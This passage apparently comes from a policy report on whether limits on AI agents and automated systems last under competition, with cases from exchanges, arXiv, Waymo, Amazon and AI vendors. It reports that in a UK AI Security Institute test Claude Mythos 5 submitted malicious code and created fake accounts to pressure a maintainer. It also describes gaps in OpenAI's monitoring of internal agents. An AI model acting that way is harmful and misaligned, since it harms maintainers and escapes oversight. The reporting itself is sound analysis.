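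Competition alone does not seem to set the caps, since Anthropic reduced them after a summer in which several rivals released strong new models. The effect of competition is clearer in the extra usage that vendors grant. OpenAI temporarily doubled Codex's limits in February 2026, when it launched a desktop app for the agent. Between 9 and 17 July it reset every subscriber's weekly quota six times. On a $100 plan, a full weekly quota is worth about $25. Woolf suspects that the resets were meant to stop heavy users from trying a competitor once their quota ran out. He calls this the cynical view, and vendors also use resets to compensate for technical faults. But the timing is consistent with his suspicion, because the resets came just as OpenAI and its rivals released new models.

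The caps changed what subscribers did. Vonk scheduled his heaviest work for just after his weekly reset, and Woolf set reminders on his phone. The caps mostly burdened heavy users, who could switch to another agent within minutes. They lasted anyway, probably because every vendor with the same shortage of computing power had to impose similar caps.

A cap that rations computing holds agents below what they can do and may limit the damage from a faulty one. But like the early restrictions on OpenAI's Dots, it is better evidence of computing supply than of restraint. Anthropic raised the caps in May because it had more computers. The agent had become no safer, so a deployer who relied on the cap for safety would have lost part of that protection without anyone making a decision about risk.

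### Two papers a month

The party receiving an agent's output can also cap it. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journal review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that moderators used to restrict the few people who greatly exceeded the practical limit on how many papers a person could write, but AI tools have made that limit uncertain.

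From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, as 闻乐 (2026) reported, because moderators have to spend time on them too.

Submissions still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

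A cap per person limits a total only if the number of people doesn't grow. Suppose that in one month 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit ten, for a total of 1,260. A cap of two cuts the total to 1,100. If the number of submitters then grows by 15%, the total is back to 1,265. Heavy submitters can also get around the cap without breaking it, because it applies to the person who submits a paper, not its co-authors. telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. In the example, each of the 20 heavy submitters would need only four willing co-authors to post all ten papers.

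The cap might still achieve its main purpose of sharing out moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. In the example, the heavy submitters' share of all papers falls from 16% to under 4%. Papers per submitter and the length of delays would therefore be better measures of success than the monthly total.

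October's figure doesn't prove that the cap had no effect on total submissions either, because a single month is a poor test. Submissions had been growing by nearly 3% a month on average over two years, which would have taken them to about 41,500 without any change of policy. The actual total was slightly higher, so any reduction was too small to see.

arXiv's cap on submissions restricts prolific authors, including honest ones, and benefits moderators and other authors. Authors can post a paper on another site, but they would lose many of the readers who look for new work on arXiv. This gives arXiv more freedom to impose a limit than a vendor has. arXiv also limits automated downloading. Maltzan (*Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, May 2026) told users that heavy load on the servers had delayed any increase in that limit.

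Similar pressure on software projects has mostly led to restrictions on who may contribute. GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets a project temporarily accept comments and proposed changes only from established contributors. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, lets its clients restrict people with a weak record to a few trial reports, which is closer to arXiv's cap. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026 after a flood of worthless ones, many of them written with AI. A cap per person would have done little against hundreds of people who each sent one bad report. Ending the payments gave everyone less reason to send one, but it also removed the reward for good reports.

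### A delay of 350 microseconds

Stock exchanges provide the best record of deliberate delay among competing automated systems. Most of the traders they slow down are computers, which can immediately send the same order to a faster exchange.

A fast trader can profit when the price of a share has changed on one exchange but orders at the old price are still waiting on another. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured similar price gaps between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500 index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on faster connections to compete for the same profits.

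IEX, an American trading venue that opened in 2013, set out to protect the waiting orders. Incoming orders pass through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which contributes to a total delay of 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Suppose the best prices on other exchanges are $10.00 to buy and $10.02 to sell, and an investor's order to buy at the midpoint, $10.01, is waiting on IEX. The prices elsewhere then fall to $9.98 and $10.00.

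1. A fast trader sees the fall and sends IEX an order to sell at $10.01.
2. While that order is in the coil, IEX's own computers receive the new prices without the delay.
3. They move the investor's order to the new midpoint, $9.99.
4. The trader's order leaves the coil and finds nobody there willing to pay $10.01.

The investor avoids overpaying by two cents a share, and the fast trader loses that profit. The delay doesn't protect an order at a fixed price in the same way, because an instruction to cancel it has to pass through the coil too. In 2020 IEX added an order type that changes its own price when a formula predicts that the market price is about to move. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the regulator's approval of the order type in court and lost in 2022.

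That regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had approved IEX as a full exchange in June 2016. The SEC decided that so short a delay didn't disqualify IEX from the rule protecting the best displayed price on any exchange. So other trading venues couldn't ignore a better price on IEX just because it took slightly longer to reach. IEX had imposed the delay unilaterally, but an outside rule kept competitors from bypassing it.

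IEX handled under 2% of American share trading when it became an exchange, and has mostly handled around 2% to 3% since. This shows that a slower exchange can survive, though the delay has not attracted most of the market. IEX's share doesn't measure how many investors wanted protection, because other exchanges pay rebates to attract orders and IEX refused to do so in its early years.

IEX has kept its delay. It mainly disadvantages fast traders, who can trade elsewhere, and the customers it benefits choose IEX partly because of it. This supports the prediction that a limit can last without an agreement between competitors if customers value it.

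### Exchanges that tried something similar

A limit that customers want at one exchange may not last when another exchange copies it. NYSE American, a smaller exchange with the same owner as the New York Stock Exchange, introduced the same delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

| Venue | Delay | Who waited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | 350 microseconds | Everyone | Kept in use |
| NYSE American | 350 microseconds | Everyone | Dropped after about two years |
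| Chicago Stock Exchange | 350 microseconds | Mainly traders accepting a waiting offer | Withdrawn in 2018 |
| Cboe EDGA | Up to 4 milliseconds | Traders accepting a waiting offer | Refused by the SEC in 2020 |
| Nasdaq (optional order type) | Half a second, later 10 milliseconds | Both sides, by choice | Shortened in 2020 |

NYSE American had a tiny share of the market, and the delay did little to increase it. Its customers could use IEX, which had built its reputation on the delay, or a faster exchange run by NYSE American's owner. The case is close to a repeal, and no accident or new safeguard explains it. A limit is probably easier to keep when it is a company's main selling point than when it is one feature among many.

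The Chicago and Cboe proposals were more controversial because the delay was unequal. A professional trader could cancel a waiting offer at once, while anyone trying to accept it had to wait. Opponents objected that investors would see prices that vanished before their orders arrived. The SEC's staff approved a version of the Chicago plan in 2017, but the commissioners suspended it for review. The exchange withdrew the plan after the New York Stock Exchange's owner bought the company. The SEC concluded that Cboe had not shown that its delay was fair to the traders it slowed down. A limit can therefore fail because a regulator thinks it favours some customers, even when its sponsor presents it as protection.

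Nasdaq's version shows how a limit can weaken while remaining in use. Since 2018, investors have been able to choose an order that must wait before trading and can then trade only with other orders that have waited. The wait was half a second until 2020, when Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds, arguing that this protected investors almost as well while causing them to miss fewer trades. In 2023 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to let an AI system adjust the wait. These changes look more like a replacement of the limit than a repeal, but the evidence that the shorter wait protects investors almost as well came from Nasdaq, which earns more when more orders trade.

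### Why exchanges gain little from ending the race

Budish, Robin Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, ask why the large exchanges don't end the speed race themselves. In their model, traders can easily move an order to a cheaper exchange, so competition pushes the fee for each trade close to zero. But a trader who wants to win races on a particular exchange can only buy the fastest data and connections from that exchange. Exchanges therefore earn their profits by selling speed, which gives them a reason to keep the race going.

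Exchanges could end the race to trade faster by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at a single price, so that an order gains no advantage by arriving a microsecond earlier. If one exchange did this alone, it would attract investors, its rivals would copy it, and traders would stop paying for speed.

With invented profits, suppose two exchanges each earn 10 a year while the race continues. If one ends the race alone, it earns 12 and its rival earns 0. If both end it, they go back to competing on fees and earn 1 each. In a single year, each does better by ending the race. But if each expects the other to copy it for good, continuing the race is worth more as long as

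δ ≥ (12 − 10) / (12 − 1) ≈ 0.18.

Almost any established company is patient enough to meet that threshold. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the two-vendor game, but there patience preserves a limit that protects customers, while here it preserves the race that the limit would end. Patient competitors keep whichever arrangement is profitable, so a vendor that earns more when its agents run longer has little reason to cooperate on slowing agents down.

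Speed races cost investors little on each trade but a lot overall. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. For a typical large company's shares, they found about one race a minute, and races accounted for roughly a fifth of all trading. They estimate that ending the races would reduce one standard measure of investors' trading costs by 17%.

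A limit can also disappear without pressure from a direct rival. Taiwan's stock exchange had no domestic competitor for the shares it listed, and it matched orders in batches every five seconds. In March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, largely to follow the practice of major exchanges abroad.

### A speed cap for every carmaker

Governments can keep rivals from undercutting a limit by imposing it on all of them at once and deciding together when to relax it. In June 2020, countries working through the United Nations adopted Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. The driver must be ready to take over when asked. The first version of the regulation capped the system's speed at 60 km/h, which made it useful mainly in traffic jams.

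The governments treated this as a first step. In June 2022 they agreed to raise the cap from 60 to 130 km/h, starting in January 2023, and to allow automatic lane changes, with further safety requirements. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car braking at the same rate needs 4.7 times as far to stop from 130 km/h as from 60. The higher cap therefore required sensors with a much longer range.

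Much of the burden of the first cap fell on buyers, who paid for a system they could use only in slow traffic. They could instead use ordinary driver assistance, which already worked at full motorway speed but required the driver to keep watching the road. But no carmaker could gain an advantage by selling a faster version of the automated system in countries that applied the rule. The United States doesn't use these UN regulations, so the limit was shared only among the countries that do.

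The 60 km/h cap may have held carmakers back less than it seems. Mercedes-Benz won the first approval under the rule in December 2021, for a system that worked up to 60 km/h. It obtained German approval for 95 km/h only in December 2024, almost two years after the rule began to allow 130 km/h. By then the company's own technology and testing were limiting the system's speed. The case shows that governments can relax a common limit in an orderly way, but it's weaker evidence that they could have kept the limit at 60 km/h if carmakers had been ready to go faster.

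## Case reports: limits tested by an accident, a customer or a rival

Individual cases can show who puts pressure on a limit and who decides what happens to it, but not how often limits last, because accidents and disputes are more likely to be reported than limits that hold without trouble. Suppose 100 companies limit their agents, and 95 keep the limits without trouble while five drop them after a public dispute. If the press covers four of the disputes and one of the 95 successes, 80% of the published cases are failures, although only 5% of the limits failed.

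A single case also has no control group, so when a company restores a limit after an accident, nobody can observe what it would have done without the accident. Several of the cases below are only months old, so a limit that still stands may not have been tested much yet.

### An accident: Waymo's cars on freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs in 15 American metropolitan areas. Until November 2026 it offered freeway rides in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its driverless cars may no longer use any freeway in California, and the company has stopped carrying passengers on freeways elsewhere. Rides on city streets continue, so the ban on one kind of road slows the taxi service without stopping it. Many trips are still possible by a slower route.

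The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the state restriction on 11 November by changing Waymo's permit. Waymo itself imposed the wider pause the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo told Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that it was working with state officials to resume freeway service, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also says that, overall, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The DMV's concern was narrower. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working.

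This was at least the third time in 2026 that Waymo had restricted freeway driving. The earlier history comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

| What happened | What Waymo did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April: six entries into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving | Lifted the restriction after improving how it tracked and handled closures |
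| 18 May: seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving the next day | Updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November: 11 more closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November, then paused freeway rides on 11 November | Pause still in force at the end of November |

The June update replaced a broad limit with a more precise safeguard. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Bay Area passengers had to wait longer than the cars to return to freeways. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the service to resume only in the days after 30 July.

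The replacement did not work well enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came days after another software update meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

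The dates are slightly uncertain. The DMV cites an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. This could be one of the earlier eight incidents or the event that the recall documents date to 9 November. If they are the same event and the DMV's date is right, the newest update had not yet failed, but the June update had failed either way. The DMV told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

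A second type of incident added to the pressure. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned intersections where a person directs traffic, and Waymo had already finished that update. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that its fixes work, but has given no date.

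Several features of the case made the limit easy to restore. Waymo owns every car in the recall, so it can't blame a customer for choosing the wrong setting. The incidents were easy to trace to freeway driving, and a single decision was enough to stop that driving. The limit returned even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo's restraint was less consistent. In May it restricted freeway driving within a day. For the autumn, accounts of the recall filing mention a software update after the first eight incidents, but no pause before the DMV acted. The company may have thought the update was enough. Waymo decided for itself when the evidence was good enough to end its first two restrictions, but under the DMV's order it needs the agency's agreement to end this one in California.

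That matters because a company tends to be optimistic about a replacement it developed itself. In a similar case reported by Claims Journal, Waymo released an update late in 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, so federal investigators are now asking whether it failed.

The DMV's order applies only to Waymo, unlike the UN speed cap, which all the carmakers had to obey. A rival with a permit for freeway driving could therefore keep offering it. This has not visibly weakened the restriction so far, since Waymo can't lift it by arguing that a competitor is gaining customers. But being the only company restricted gives Waymo a stronger reason to hurry its fix than it would have if its rivals faced the same limit.

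The pause may not make travel safer. Passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now go by ordinary car, and if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on freeways, total crashes could rise. The company's 95% figure covers all its driverless passenger miles, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways, let alone near road workers.

### An accident: Amazon's sign-off rule

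Amazon denies that the second limit existed in the form reported. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Fortune reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted code changes. This would have been an organisation-level approval prompt, because the AI tool could still write a change but an experienced person would have to approve it.

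Any opposition to the rule probably came from inside Amazon, which had been urging its engineers to use AI tools. Waiting for senior approval would have used up some of the time those tools saved. But no published account names anyone who opposed the rule.

Amazon disputes press reports about both the cause of a series of incidents and the remedy. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. The company called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools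 "false".

Both accounts could be largely true. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme for about 335 of the systems that matter most to customers. According to Treadwell's document, "temporary safety practices" would add "controlled friction" to changes in those systems. If the extra checks applied to every change, whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny a new rule for AI users while still slowing their work. This is a guess, but it fits the quoted words better than the idea that either side invented its version.

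Amazon has confirmed a similar rule at its cloud business. After an earlier interruption there, which press reports had linked to its coding agent Kiro, Amazon required a second person to review any access to live systems. It blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused trouble with any tool, and applied the rule to everyone. A rule like this slows agents without singling them out, so it is less likely to look like a judgement on a product the company also sells.

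A 90-day programme that began in mid-March would have run out in mid-June, but no public statement confirms whether Amazon ended the sign-off rule, extended it or made it permanent. Two later items are weak evidence at most, since both are consistent with the extra sign-offs having lapsed or continued. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes the company's top security engineer as saying that people are "not terribly consistent" as reviewers. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for engineers that stresses results over the choice of tools.

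If a throttle has an expiry date, someone has to argue for keeping it rather than for removing it. By June the outages were three months in the past, but engineers were still facing delays.

### Agents that were not on the market

OpenAI also had to respond to unexpected activity by its agents on US government websites. It was training and evaluating those agents, not selling them, so no customers were pressing for a faster version. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a limit survives competition for sales.

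The relevant change at OpenAI is broader monitoring. The evaluation group METR reported in October 2026 that when two outside researchers began testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote that month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The website incidents were probably not the only reason for the change, because the outside test had also exposed the gap. Monitoring also doesn't limit agents by itself, since they can work at full speed while somebody watches.

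### A customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted two limits on the US military's use of its Claude models: no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. Each limit bans a use but leaves a slower or smaller version of it available. The military could still use Claude in a weapon system if a person decided whether to attack, and could still investigate individuals.

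Anthropic set these limits as the vendor, and its customer, the Pentagon, insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already govern weapons and surveillance, and that a private supplier should not have a say in military operations. It also said that it had no intention of doing either of the things Anthropic feared.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained both limits in a February 2026 statement. He thought current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, but he didn't rule out such weapons permanently. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a profile of anyone, on a scale human analysts could never reach. The limit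 on autonomous weapons should therefore loosen as models improve, while the limit on surveillance becomes more important.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about the two uses themselves than about who would decide on them if the Pentagon's plans changed. If the Pentagon really had no plans for either use, Anthropic's terms would have restricted it little in practice, and dropping them would have done little harm to Anthropic's cause.

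After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic objected that the government had previously applied such labels only to companies tied to foreign adversaries, and that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another.

Other vendors were ready to sell, and OpenAI announced its own agreement at the end of February, within hours of the breakdown. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes terms that allow all lawful purposes but exclude domestic mass surveillance and using AI to independently direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This appears to give the Pentagon some power over the limit, because it writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules in force when it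 was signed, and that it would keep its own safeguards and put security-cleared staff in the loop. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to similar terms, with language against the same two uses but no right to veto lawful military decisions.

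The rivals thus kept much of Anthropic's language but gave up most of the vendor's power to enforce it. These limits may hold in practice, but the work is classified, so rivals, journalists and voters can't check. A limit that depends on the customer's own reading of the law could easily remain in writing without restraining the customer. The treaty rules on bullets became similarly hard to check once they depended on what a soldier intended.

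In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

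That argument has some force. A military that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier won't weaken it during a crisis, and Anthropic had shown it was willing to refuse. Anthropic denied in its court filings that it could switch off or alter a model already running on the military's systems. But any vendor shapes a model's behaviour in training, before delivery. Taken literally, the majority's reasoning would make OpenAI and Google risks as well. Anthropic differed from them because it openly disagreed with the customer, which is also why the California court saw a punishment for speech.

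On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Of the five outcomes for a throttle, this is closest to "left behind". Anthropic kept its terms, and the customer took its business to vendors with looser ones. In the two-vendor game, a vendor that keeps a limit alone earns less. Here the customer could also punish the vendor, so keeping a limit alone does more harm to the vendor than the lost sales. Few customers have that power, so the case is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary company asks its vendor for fewer restrictions.

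### A rival: Fable and Mythos

Since 9 November 2026, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model as two products with different limits. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. This arrangement bars Fable users from certain tasks and so limits how many people can use the model's full capability.

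Anthropic imposed the limit on itself. Attackers and legitimate security researchers outside approved organisations have the most reason to want it gone. Any rival that offers the same capability without an application could hope to win over the researchers.

The arrangement is looser than the one in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. The public can now use a current model of the same line, and only the version without the strongest safeguards needs approval. Anthropic seems to have mostly replaced a limit on access with a safeguard on particular requests. Whether this is as safe depends on how often Fable's safeguards miss a dangerous request, and that rate matters more as the number of users grows.

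OpenAI chose a similar limit instead of undercutting Anthropic's. It had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it offered verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI's programme was easier to join than Anthropic's because it accepted individuals who proved their identity as well as organisations. Two close competitors can therefore keep comparable limits without a treaty or law, at least while both fear being blamed for a serious attack. This resembles the coordination problem in the two-vendor game more than the prisoner's dilemma.

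But other models can help find serious flaws too. In October, PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. Whatever access those researchers had, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos could not limit this kind of ability to its approved customers. The researchers reported the flaws, but attackers can run such audits too.

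Developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, can't maintain this kind of restriction. They can train a model to refuse, but a user with the files can train the refusals away, and the developer has no account to suspend. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, and The Rundown AI reported that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Coding ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill, but the gap suggests that restricted access gives defenders time. If open models reach the level of today's Mythos in a year, the limit will have given defenders about a year to fix the vulnerabilities Mythos can find.

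Unauthorised users have also got past the restriction. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Anthropic investigated, and nothing suggested that the group had done serious harm. One approved organisation with weak security is enough to let outsiders in, and a commercial vendor has an incentive to approve more organisations.

An approved user can also lose control of the agent. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access and without cybersecurity safeguards, and reported no resulting harm. Checking customers' identities does not prevent this, since the institute was a highly trustworthy customer. The risk calls for a limit on what the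 agent can reach or do without approval.

By December 2026, competition had therefore not forced Anthropic to drop its approval requirement for Mythos, but the requirement had been less effective at containing the capability. Eight months is also a short time, and a limit on a vendor's most dangerous product brings benefits that an ordinary approval prompt does not, including publicity and the goodwill of governments.

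### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement for people to supervise AI systems. Article 14 covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

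- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

Under these rules, a deployer could let an agent run for hours without approving each action, as long as someone competent could follow its work and stop it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

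The warning about over-reliance addresses the weakness Anthropic's paid testers showed when they approved most of the dangerous commands, but the article does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A deployer could install a stop button and appoint a supervisor who approves nearly everything. An inspector could confirm that the button exists much more easily than that the supervisor is paying attention.

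Article 14 also covers less than its reputation suggests. A general coding or shopping agent comes under it if its intended use falls into one of the listed high-risk categories, not merely because the agent acts on its own. Most of the approval prompts that vendors relaxed in 2026 were therefore outside the rule.

Where it does apply, it is a common limit, because a provider from any country has to comply to sell a high-risk system in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which would outweigh the gain from most breaches if inspectors found them.

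But the rule is untested because it has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. It also presented the delay as part of a drive to make European business more competitive. Even when all vendors face the same limit, they can press for a later start, and governments worry about rivals abroad.

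The United States has no equivalent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines far cleverer than people.

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company could do both without slowing its agents down, capping what they do or asking a person to approve anything. If the auditors test whether safeguards work, they might make it harder for companies to leave existing throttles unenforced.

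The next deadline under the Accord is 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for internal controls are due. Those standards could include limits on agents, most plausibly the agents companies use for their own research. A company that dropped such a limit would break a promise but no law, and limits on research agents would not slow the agents its customers use.
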